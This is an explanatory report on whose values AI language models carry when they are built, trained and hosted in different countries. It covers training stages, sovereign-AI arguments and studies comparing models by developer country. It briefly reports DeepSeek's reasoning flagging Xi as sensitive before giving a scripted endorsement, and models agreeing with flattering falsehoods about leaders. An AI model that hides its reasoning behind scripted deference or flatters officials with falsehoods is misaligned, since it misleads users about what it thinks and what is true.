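# Whose values are imprinted when AI models are trained in one country for users in another

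## How a model gets its values, and the places involved in making it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text should continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People ask them for recipes and computer code, and also what to think about abortion, immigration or their own government, so the answers contain judgements as well as facts. Those judgements come from choices people made while building the model. The builders, their computers and the users are often in different countries. This raises the questions of whose values the users get, and whether a country has any say because it hosts a model, meaning that the data centre that trains or runs the model is on its territory.

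Sherkala, a model for Kazakh speakers released in 2025, is a case where the places are far apart. Inception, a company in the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, built it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and with the Californian chip maker Cerebras. According to Inception's *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*, the technical description that accompanies the model, the partners trained it on sixteen machines of a supercomputer named Condor Galaxy 2. That supercomputer is in California, as Cerebras has stated. In the launch announcement, which Cerebras also published, the partners offered the model to more than 13 million Kazakh speakers. So a developer in the United Arab Emirates trained a model in the United States for use in Kazakhstan. (The developer is the organisation that chooses a model's data, training objectives and rules of behaviour.)

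The partners built Sherkala from Llama 3.1, an existing model from the Californian company Meta, by training it further on 45.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kazakh, English, Russian and Turkish text. Californians at Meta and Cerebras therefore shaped Sherkala, but they would have shaped it just as much if the sixteen machines had been in Dubai. Inception describes no role for the people who live near the data centre.

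### The stages at which values enter

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's values as the positions behind its answers to questions that call for judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than questions of fact, such as the current immigration rate. Developers and others can affect these positions at several points.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes in full how a model was made at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its collection held 2,668 billion tokens, of which 2,180 billion came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 3.7 billion from Wikipedia. The team filtered the text by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, and decided how much of each source to use. Every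 filter involves a judgement about which writing to include, and people working at American institutions made those judgements about web pages written all over the world. Nobody has settled how much of a model's later outlook comes from pretraining, and Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left this stage out of their experiments.

Post-training comes next and shapes how a model answers, what it refuses and which values it expresses. It usually begins with example answers to thousands of questions, written by people or another model, and training makes the model more likely to answer in the same manner. Bhatia and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters. They took four pretrained models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained each on two public sets of examples. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations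 between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and a language model generated the other, Alpaca. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, collected five answers per question, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance, and its drift as the change in those probabilities between two points in training.

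On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The researchers think the neutral shift probably arose because GPT-3.5 favoured neutral, refusal-like replies, which the new models copied. If they are right, a tendency formed at OpenAI in San Francisco passed into models from Meta and Alibaba through a file of conversations. Whoever picks the file makes the decision at this stage, and that is normally someone on the developer's staff. Inception and its partners trained Sherkala on examples in Kazakh, English and Russian, and added a separate safety set intended partly for what they call cultural alignment.

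Preference ratings often come next. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training moves the model toward the kind they prefer. In one common method, proximal policy optimisation, engineers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the main model to score well on those predictions while limiting how far it changes from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the main model directly on the rated pairs. Raters are often contractors, sometimes on another continent, but the developer hires them and writes their instructions.

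Bhatia and colleagues concluded that ratings rarely undo the values that example answers have set, though their own figures are more mixed. On climate change, training on a standard set of ratings raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.01 with direct preference optimisation, 0.20 with proximal policy optimisation and 0.27 with SimPO. Their explanation of why the effect is usually weak is still persuasive. The two answers in a pair tend to express the same values, so a preference between them carries little information about values. When they constructed pairs that expressed different values, the ratings reshaped the model. This suggests that a rater's background matters mainly when the developer lets raters choose between answers that express different views.

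A constitution, meaning a written set of principles used to train or judge a model's behaviour, can replace many of those raters. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model rates candidate answers by picking the one that better fits the principles. This shifts influence from the raters to the people who write the principles, usually the developer's employees. However, the makers of the Swiss model Apertus used a national charter to train it, and Anthropic has experimented with principles written by members of the public.

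OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and compares it to a written constitution that needs rulings and clarifications for cases its drafters did not foresee. It trains its models to follow the document but does not tie the text to any one training method. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI also collects outside comments, which it credits with many revisions, but a group of staff from several departments approves the final wording.

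The system prompt involves no training. It is text that the company running a model places ahead of the user's message to tell the model how to behave in that product. OpenAI (2025) ranked the sources of instruction in that year's version of the Spec. Root rules, which nothing can override, came first, and system rules, which only OpenAI can set, came second. Below these were instructions from the customers who build applications on its models, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that give way to context. OpenAI can vary the system rules with the product or the user's age, and a customer may not know that a system message exists. OpenAI promised that, in its own consumer products, adapting a model to a locality would never override anything above the guidelines unless the law required it.

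OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* replaced that version in October 2026 and reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The division of labour is also broadly the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, application builders direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Owning the land under a data centre gives nobody a role in this arrangement, although a government could still influence the model through the law.

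Finally, separate programs called filters check users' requests or the model's draft answers and block some of them. Whoever operates the service decides what the filters block. The operator may be the developer, or a bank, ministry or start-up in another country that has built a product on the developer's model.

### Training, inference and two kinds of refusal

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model (Sherkala has eight billion). Inference means running the finished model to answer users, which doesn't change the weights. The two can happen thousands of kilometres apart. Inception lets people download Sherkala's weights, and the model's description includes a few lines of code that load them on the reader's own computer and ask, in Kazakh, for some good Kazakh dishes. A student in Almaty who runs that code uses no machine in California, but she is still bound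 by Meta's licence and acceptable use policy. A company's rules can therefore apply in places where the company has no equipment.

Refusals can also come from either the model or the service around it. Post-training can teach a model to decline certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with them. A service can also use a filter to block an answer that the model would otherwise have given. The two may look alike to the user, but the service's filter doesn't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. OpenAI draws a related distinction between the model, which the Spec describes, and the product around it, which has further layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

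If a model's weights are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them, an investigator can test whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a system prompt or filter. She runs the model on her own machine without either and asks again. With a closed model, outsiders mostly have to infer the source. The source also affects what a host government could do. If inference takes place on its territory, it could demand a filter there without anyone retraining the model. To change the weights, it would need either the developer's cooperation or a copy of the weights and the means to train them further.

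### Five places behind the words "trained in"

When people say that a model was "trained in" a country, they may mean any of five places. The literal meaning is where the hardware is, and even that can be hard to determine. G42 announced Nanda 87B, a Hindi and English model that Inception and the same partners built on a larger version of Llama 3.1. According to Outlook Business' *Abu Dhabi’s G42 Launches Largest Hindi Language AI Model, NANDA 87B*, it was trained on Condor Galaxy, which is a network of supercomputers. The first two are in California, and Cerebras (2024) chose Dallas, Texas, for the third.

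People who say a model was trained in a country often mean that its developer is based there, and that staff there choose the data, the examples and the constitution. For most purposes this is the more informative location, because most of the decisions described above happen there. A model can have more than one such location. Sherkala has developers in Abu Dhabi and California, and also inherits Meta's earlier decisions.

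The raters may live in yet another country, and so may the people who wrote the text. Data's origin can mean the country its writers lived in or the language they used, and the two can easily differ. Russian text in Sherkala's training collection could have come from Moscow or from Almaty. The last group is the users, who give the model instructions when they use it, though a developer that wants their business has a reason to anticipate their preferences long before then. Sherkala exists to serve Kazakh speakers, whether or not any of them helped make it.

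### The same run in another country

Suppose a developer has fixed the training text and its order, the code, the objective and the random starting weights. It trains a model in Finland, then sends the same files to a data centre in Texas and trains a second one. Should we expect the second model to have different values?

The arithmetic gives no reason to expect it. Training repeats one small step a great many times. In its simplest form the step is

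θ(next) = θ − η · g(θ, B)

where θ stands for the current weights, B for the batch of text being read, g for the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that text, and η for the size of the step. Practical methods add refinements, such as running averages of g, but they take the same inputs. The country does not appear among them. If the data centre's location is to make a difference, it has to do so by changing the text, the code, the objective or the starting point, and then the run is no longer identical.

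The two sets of weights will not match digit for digit, however, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Using chips of different makes introduces further discrepancies, and all of these accumulate over a long training run.

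Groeneveld and colleagues trained their model in two places to check whether their code worked equally well on chips from the two main manufacturers. One run used AMD chips on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and the other used Nvidia chips on a cluster belonging to the company MosaicML. The text came in exactly the same order both times, though the batches differed slightly in size. By two trillion tokens, the two models performed almost identically on the team's evaluations. This is only indirect evidence about values, because the evaluations measured things like commonsense reasoning and the prediction of unseen text, and included no questions about immigration or abortion. A model balanced between two answers to a moral question might conceivably favor one answer after one run and the other after the next, but that could also happen between two runs in the same building. Rounding errors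 don't favor the opinions of the country where the computer is located, so anyone who wanted to attribute a difference to the host country would first have to show that it exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

### Three tests for a claim of influence

Physical hosting alone therefore does not explain a model's values. A host could still influence them indirectly, for instance by bargaining with the developer over what goes into the training. In this report, "alignment influence" means a change in a model's values, refusals or constitution that a particular group brought about. A claim that hosting produced such a change has to pass three tests.

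An agreement or a revised set of principles is weak evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, because models do not always follow the documents written for them. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Better evidence comes from putting the same questions to the model before and after, as Bhatia and colleagues did with their successive copies, or to the versions offered in two countries. Inception's published results for Sherkala show better Kazakh than Llama's and include tests for misinformation and bias, but they do not establish what stance the model takes on a disputed question.

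If a developer opens a data centre in a monarchy and its chatbot soon becomes more deferential about the king, hosting may not be the cause. The company may want customers there, a state fund may have invested in it, or the law may punish insults to the crown wherever the server is. If the developer would have made the same change for a country with the same customers, investment and law but no data centre, hosting did not cause it. Sometimes the causes can't be fully separated, most obviously where a law applies only to computers on the national territory, and then hosting is partly responsible.

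The host population, meaning the people who live where the data centre stands, may want something quite different from what the ministry that negotiated for it wants. Even an elected government may settle the terms in private, on a matter that never came up in an election. If the residents had influence, there should be an identifiable route from their views to the model, such as a vote on the terms, a consultation that changed the text of the model's constitution, or paid work as raters whose judgements the developer used.

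## Four views of who sets a model's values and who should

Some people think that hosting a model in a data center in their country gives the country power over the company that uses it, though few of them believe the location itself affects the model's opinions. Others think the company stays in control wherever it rents its machines. Still others care more about who should decide than who does. Some of them want the public to write a model's rules, and some want certain limits that no country, company or majority could remove.

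### Hosting brings control

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued for national AI on cultural grounds at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. By Nvidia's account, he said such a system "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, replied that this was why his government was building language models and acquiring computing power. Al Olama asked what Huang would do as leader of a developing country, and Huang said he would start by putting the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model.

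Part of the argument is about trade. At Davos in January 2026, Huang called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource", according to New Kerala's *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026). A country that exports its ore and imports the steel loses most of the profit and has no control over what the foreign mill makes. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once spoke about the importance of every country* quotes a similar complaint Huang made in a November 2023 earnings call, that countries could not afford to export their culture and have somebody else sell it back to them as AI.

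Nvidia calls the remedy sovereign AI. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, written for the company, defines it as a country's ability to make AI with its own infrastructure, data, workers and businesses. A sovereign model is one that a country builds or controls at home to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, though Russian law defines "sovereign model" more narrowly.

Data centres matter here primarily because local courts and police have authority over them. In *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, Tarre (2026) summarised the company's argument that a model run on local machines by local operators can be subject to local law alone. If a ministry in Jakarta objects to what a chatbot says and the servers are near the city, it can send an inspector, and a judge can order the operator to comply. With servers in Virginia, the ministry has to persuade the company or ask the United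 States for help.

A host country also has things that AI companies want, such as land, electricity and a location outside the United States. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) that American companies have a reason to build abroad because they are vulnerable if all their infrastructure is in one country. A government can ask for something in return. *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, advised Australia to make American data centre construction conditional on promises of access to the companies' models. A government in the same position could also ask for changes in how the models behave. Once a company has spent billions on a site, it cannot move it, which should strengthen the host's position.

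There is some evidence that this kind of bargaining works. Yang and Li (2025), in *Offshore Embeddedness Beyond the Wall*, studied how two Chinese cloud companies, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud, won business in five Southeast Asian countries between 2015 and 2024. The host governments had reasons for distrust, including Chinese laws under which companies are expected to help with intelligence work. But they let the companies in, in exchange for local data storage, audits, data centres and the transfer of skills. The companies accepted, and also separated their local businesses from Chinese control in ways that the hosts could verify. Alibaba's share of the regional market rose from 3.7% in 2018 to 15.2% in 2023. The governments' threats were also credible, since Indonesia blocked Steam and PayPal in 2022 for breaking its licensing rules. Yang and Li studied cloud services and data, so applying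 their finding to a model's values is an extrapolation, but a company that will reorganise itself to enter a market might also be willing to change a few of its model's refusals.

Finally, a data centre can help a country gain people who know how to build models. In IANS's *Countries must build their own AI capacity* (2026), Huang said that domestic infrastructure supports a nation's researchers, students and start-ups. Engineers who learn to run a large cluster may later train a model of their own, which would give the country its own developer. OpenAI (2025) offers governments a programme called OpenAI for Countries, in which it will help build a data centre in the country, provide a version of ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture", and help raise a national start-up fund.

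Several governments have adopted at least part of this reasoning. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argued in a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), that sovereign AI capability "relies on secure, onshore data centre infrastructure". Two months earlier, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had promised national AI standards that would build on the government's expectations for data centres, "with our values as the benchmark". In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, experts said Britain's £1.1 billion plan marks a turn toward practical national control of critical digital resources.

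Nvidia profits if governments believe Huang's argument, because it sells the chips, though the argument could still be right. Basu (2026), in *I am giving you money!*, described sovereign AI as Huang's route to a vast new class of customers at a time when some of Nvidia's existing customers looked financially shaky. Nvidia has put roughly $10 billion into Europe, and in Berlin in October 2026 it introduced a package for governments that combines its chips with its own new family of open-weight models. A country that bought the package would host a model whose initial values came from an American company. Huang resigned the following month, according to Nvidia, but the company still has the same interest in selling to governments.

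### The developer decides

The opposing view is that a data centre is rented machinery. A model's values come from the developer's staff wherever the machines are, just as a novelist's opinions do not depend on where the book is printed. On this view, a country that wants a say in a model's values should start, buy, regulate or persuade a developer, none of which requires a data centre. Defenders of hosting can answer that control of the machinery can still give a government influence over content, since governments have often censored books by licensing printers.

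Some of Huang's own remarks support this view. In September 2026 he compared AI to a cake with five layers. Energy is at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure such as data centres, models, and finally data and applications, which he called the most important. He said each country should decide which layers to invest in and that none has to develop them all. A country could therefore invest in data centres but import its models, which would be shaped by other people's decisions. Lee likewise described sovereign models as the work of local teams using local data, and those teams could do that work on rented machines abroad.

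The developer's own government may also have a say in a model's values. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, complained in Information Age that a single press conference in Washington could put Australia's AI plans in doubt, saying "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." Ralston was worried about Australia's reliance on foreign suppliers, not about chatbots' opinions, but a country that cannot replace a system has little power to demand changes to it. OpenAI coordinates its offers to foreign governments with the American government, and expects partner countries to invest in expanding Stargate, its data centre project.

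People can accept this description of how things work and still regret it. Some would go further and say that developers ought to decide, because they understand the system best, a court can hold them responsible for it, and users who dislike the result can go to a competitor. OpenAI lists free competition and people's freedom to choose how they direct AI among the democratic principles it wants to spread. If customers really can leave, they have some influence over the developer without voting on its rules.

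### The public should write the rules

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American nonprofit, announced an experiment with Anthropic. It argued that public input into the behaviour of models was "crucial" because generative AI was going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. CIP and the researchers who worked with it on the experiment, which they called Collective Constitutional AI, hold that developers should not be the only ones who decide how models behave.

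They also thought the public could do it because citizens can read, debate and amend a constitution, which they can't do with a model's eight billion weights. CIP and Anthropic asked a representative group of 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave and trained a model on the resulting principles. CIP hoped that communities in other countries would use similar methods to make models suited to their own cultures, and that developers would apply such methods to general-purpose models too.

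This argument gives no special place to people who live near the data centres. By November 2026, a proposed data centre in Queensland with Anthropic as its main tenant had drawn 595 public submissions that opposed it or asked for a delay on environmental grounds, and two that clearly supported it. The neighbours have a strong claim to be heard about the site, but someone in Brisbane or Lagos who talks to Claude every day has at least as much at stake as they do in how it answers a question about abortion. A deal between a developer and a ministry is also no substitute for asking the users.

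### Some limits should hold everywhere

The public can vote for cruel rules, and governments can impose them without a vote. Human rights protect people from their own governments and sometimes from their neighbours, so they would offer little protection if a government or a local majority could cancel them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1948, gives everyone the freedom to seek and receive information "through any media and regardless of frontiers". On the human rights view, a developer should refuse if a host government orders it to make its chatbot deny a massacre or report users who criticise the president, even if the order is lawful, most voters approve and the servers are in that country. OpenAI has endorsed part of this view. It counts preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among its democratic principles,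 and treats respect for human rights as part of AI safety.

The safety argument is different because it concerns people outside the country that makes the rule. If a model helps someone in one country make a dangerous pathogen, people in every other country are at risk too, though they had no vote on what the model may explain. A limit that any host country could waive would protect very few people. With open weights, one permissive country could be enough to create the risk, since anyone can copy the files from there.

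OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, already sets fixed limits through its root rules, which no customer or user can override. People who want universal limits still have to say who should write them, because treaty negotiators, a court and a developer's staff might well produce different lists.

### Facts, morals and possible agreement

Those who credit the host and those who credit the developer disagree mainly about what causes a model's values to change, which measurements can help to settle. The claims that Kazakh speakers deserve a say in how a Kazakh model answers, and that a right to information should outweigh a local law, are moral ones that measurements cannot prove.

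The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Huang's argument contains a moral premise, that a nation should own the intelligence made from its culture, and a causal one, that domestic infrastructure helps it do so. A minister in Astana could accept the moral premise without the causal one, spend the whole budget on Kazakh linguists and engineers, and rent computers in California, as the makers of Sherkala did. CIP's position also depends on a causal claim, the surprising one that developers decide a model's values. CIP took the public's principles to Anthropic because Anthropic could train a model on them, so it can agree that developers decide while objecting to that arrangement.

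Agreement is possible on the moral side too. A ban on helping to make weapons or persecute dissidents leaves most of a model's constitution undecided. A national public could write the rest, including how the model should discuss marriage, religion or the monarchy. Agreement is harder when the fixed limits extend to subjects on which societies deeply disagree, such as abortion or blasphemy, because someone then has to decide whether a local rule is a legitimate difference or a violation of rights.

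Probably nobody in this debate objects to models that are better at Kazakh. Huang's phrase about codifying a culture covers a model's fluency and local knowledge as well as its moral outlook, but the first two can improve without changing the third. A model might be able to recite every Kazakh proverb while its answers about immigration still reflect training on conversations with GPT-3.5. A more fluent model is valuable to a country, but may give it no say over the model's values.

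### The questions that divide them

1. Do models from different countries answer disputed questions differently, and does the developer's country explain the difference? People who think the developer decides would expect it to.
2. When a company from one country trains or runs its model in another, do any of the host's values appear in the model?
3. Which laws apply because of where the machines or the data are, and do any of them govern what a model may say?
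4. What have host governments obtained from AI companies? Investment and access to models would support only part of the case for hosting. Changes in values or refusals would support the rest, if the companies would not have made them anyway.
5. If a country makes its own model, as Switzerland has, can it give the model values of its own, and who chooses them?
6. How much of a foreign base model's outlook survives when a national team trains it further?
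7. Does a model behave differently when members of the public write its rules, and do developers go on using those rules?
8. Who is entitled to a say: the people who live near a data centre, the whole nation, the model's users, or everyone whom it affects? And which limits, if any, should be beyond the reach of them all?

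## Whether a model's outlook follows its developer's country

If developers decide a model's values, models from Beijing and San Francisco should differ, at least on subjects where people in the two cities disagree. Researchers have tested this with biographies, imaginary military clashes, United Nations resolutions and Swiss referendums. Chinese and American models do differ over China itself. The developer's country seems to predict much less about a model's views on domestic policy, and a few results are the opposite of what nationality would suggest.

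### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

Chatbots often answer direct questions about their politics inconsistently, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested them indirectly in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. In the revised version of their study, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the figure, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The first request gave no hint that the description would be checked for opinions, so the descriptions should resemble what an ordinary user gets.

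The researchers took the names from a database built on Wikipedia and asked their questions in the six official languages of the UN (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), or as many of them as each model supports. They also gave each figure tags, such as being for or against the European Union, adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to code party manifestos. A model's score on a tag is its average rating of everyone with that tag, and its scores on all 61 tags make up its political profile. A single axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation between profiles.

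The developer's region affected a model's outlook. Western models were especially favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais from G42 and Silma from a Saudi company, were at the conservative nationalist extreme. When Chinese models answered in Chinese and American models in English, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. However, this comparison varies both developer and language, and language had its own effect. Across all the models, questions in Chinese produced answers more favourable to China, and questions in Russian produced answers more critical of the West.

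Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was much more favourable to progressive figures than Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures concerned with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured economic planning and was more supportive of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, a company's intended customers may influence its model's outlook as much as its country does.

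The method's second stage has a weakness because each model rates its own descriptions. Two models might write equally warm descriptions but apply different standards for "positive". The differences may also be modest. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", though he expects them to add up across many users.

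### Favouring the home side

A model could share its developer's ideology without favouring the developer's country. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested for such favouritism by asking four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The four were GPT-4o, Grok and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

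Only DeepSeek favoured its home leader, and only in comparison with the other models. It rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other three did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still and marked Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. When the researchers asked it in English about countries and territories, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral did not rate Macron especially highly. Both American models rated Donald Trump negatively, and Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy highly at a time when Musk was attacking him.

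DeepSeek's outlook seems to come from both Chinese text in its training data and its post-training. It rated Xi and China more highly when the questions were in Chinese, which suggests that it had absorbed opinions from Chinese text. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in one case that reasoning described Xi as a highly sensitive topic and included a reminder to avoid commenting on domestic policy. The final answer then declared resolute support for his leadership. This looks more like the result of a rule learned in post-training than an opinion absorbed from Chinese text.

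Chang and colleagues also tested whether a favourable attitude towards a leader makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods about him. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourable to be towards each leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements, some flattering, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears, and others damaging, such as that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more both models agreed with the flattering falsehoods. Favourable attitudes mostly reduced agreement with the damaging ones, but the effect was weak in GPT-4o, and DeepSeek rejected the damaging claims about Xi and Macron whatever its assigned attitude. Because the researchers assigned the attitudes, the experiment cannot show that DeepSeek's own view of Xi makes it more likely to accept falsehoods about him.

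### When the preference appears

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which a national preference enters. They tested seven small open-weight models, from Meta, Google, Mistral and four Chinese companies, before and after post-training. The models read short stories about two countries in conflict and chose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. In one story, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace and is shot down. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second calls the intrusion deliberate. Bladon and Bent switched the countries around to cancel out any habit of choosing the first answer, and based their main results on the 31 of the 79 stories in which the two questions usually produced consistent preferences.

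They scored each model's preference for China as

ln P(China) − ln P(other country)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before and +2.91 after, which is about 18 to 1 for China. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour. The exception was Yi, from the company 01.AI, which moved slightly against.

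Six out of seven is suggestive, but if both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave the hypothesis more support (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. When it had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its odds for China fell to about 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices were almost evenly split. The shifts also did not simply favour the developer's country, since Mistral's model disfavoured France when the stories were in English and favoured it only when they were in French.

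Even so, the change in Qwen is hard to explain by pretraining alone, and it fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the choice of example answers changed a model's stance on immigration. The pretrained models may have had preferences that the test missed. Bladon and Bent also could not tell whether Alibaba intended the change or caused it accidentally while training Qwen to be helpful.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers evidence from inside the models. It describes a way to find recurring patterns of internal activity, called "features", that one model has and another lacks. In a newer Qwen model, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. In a Llama model from Meta, they found one for American exceptionalism. When they artificially strengthened either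 the Communist Party feature or the American exceptionalism feature, the model began to produce that kind of content unprompted, but the same intervention did almost nothing in the other model.

### Voting at the United Nations

The pattern does not hold when models vote on international resolutions. Chupilkin (2026, *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*) gave four models the full texts of 5,555 non-unanimous resolutions that the UN General Assembly has adopted since 1946. Each model had to vote for, vote against or abstain on each resolution, judging only its substance and representing no country.

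Chupilkin compared the models with real countries in two ways. The simpler one counts opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, and calculates

S = 1 − Σ(m − c)² / 4N

where m and c are the model's and the country's votes on each of N resolutions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and voting on opposite sides every time gives 0. The other method places everyone on a single line and gives more weight to resolutions that reliably divide countries into camps. The last column below uses that second method to compare the models with the five permanent members of the Security Council.

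| Model | Developer's country | Share of all resolutions supported | Share supported of the 2,104 that the US opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) backed | Nearest permanent member, 2001–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia |
| Gemini | United States | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet | United States | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia |
| DeepSeek | China | 37.8% | 36.1% | France |

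All four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member. On the simpler score, DeepSeek agreed less with China than with any of the other four members.

This result doesn't mean that GPT-5 supports the Kremlin. Every resolution on the list had already passed, and many endorse popular aims such as ending hunger. A model that approves of the aim will tend to vote yes, whereas American diplomats often object to something else in the text. Chupilkin also used only one prompt, in English, and collected only one answer per resolution. Still, the result shows that a government's conduct can differ from the ideas a model picks up in training, even when the model and the government come from the same country.

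### Moral values and domestic policy

Governments' votes are a poor guide to what their citizens believe. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares Claude with people, using the World Values Survey, a survey of large samples of people worldwide about religion, family, politics and morality. Pourdavood chose 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly, asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times, and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated best with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States, where Anthropic is based, came 14th at 0.77, and Libya came last at 0.28.

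On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. For instance, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concluded that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This is true of averages, but an average of thousands of people almost never reaches 10, even when a great many of them answer 10, as they must have in the country that averaged 9.02. Claude's answers are less strange than the comparison suggests, because they look like those of one very liberal person.

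Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just told him he is gay. Adding a sentence that named the user's country (one of 12) hardly changed the substance of the advice. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. But one sentence is a weak cue, and a user who described local customs in detail might get different advice.

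Removing the system prompt from the survey had a larger effect, raising Claude's refusal rate from 14.9% to 44.4%. On the questions Claude answered both times, its answers were nearly identical. Pourdavood suspects that Anthropic's constitution produced these values, because a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response pushes answers to the end of the scale. However, Pourdavood tested only Anthropic's models, so the same values might come from training text or raters and appear in models whose makers use no constitution.

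On domestic policy, Chinese models mostly seem to share liberal values of this kind, which suggests that the values don't come from a model being American. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire called Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. One question asks whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, and all clustered to the left of the parliament's average. Country of origin did not predict a model's position (p = 0.872). Leading models from different companies agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party did.

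According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Peng and colleagues tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most leaned left or centre-left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), summarising earlier research, places DeepSeek in the same economically left, socially liberal majority but says it differs from the other models on geopolitics.

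One plausible reading is that the developer's country matters most on subjects its government cares about. China's government, for example, has firm views about Taiwan but probably none about Swiss wages. However, Barmettler's sample included no developers from Arab countries, whose models stood out most in Buyl and colleagues' study. A test on Swiss issues in German could also easily miss smaller differences.

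### How far to trust the tests

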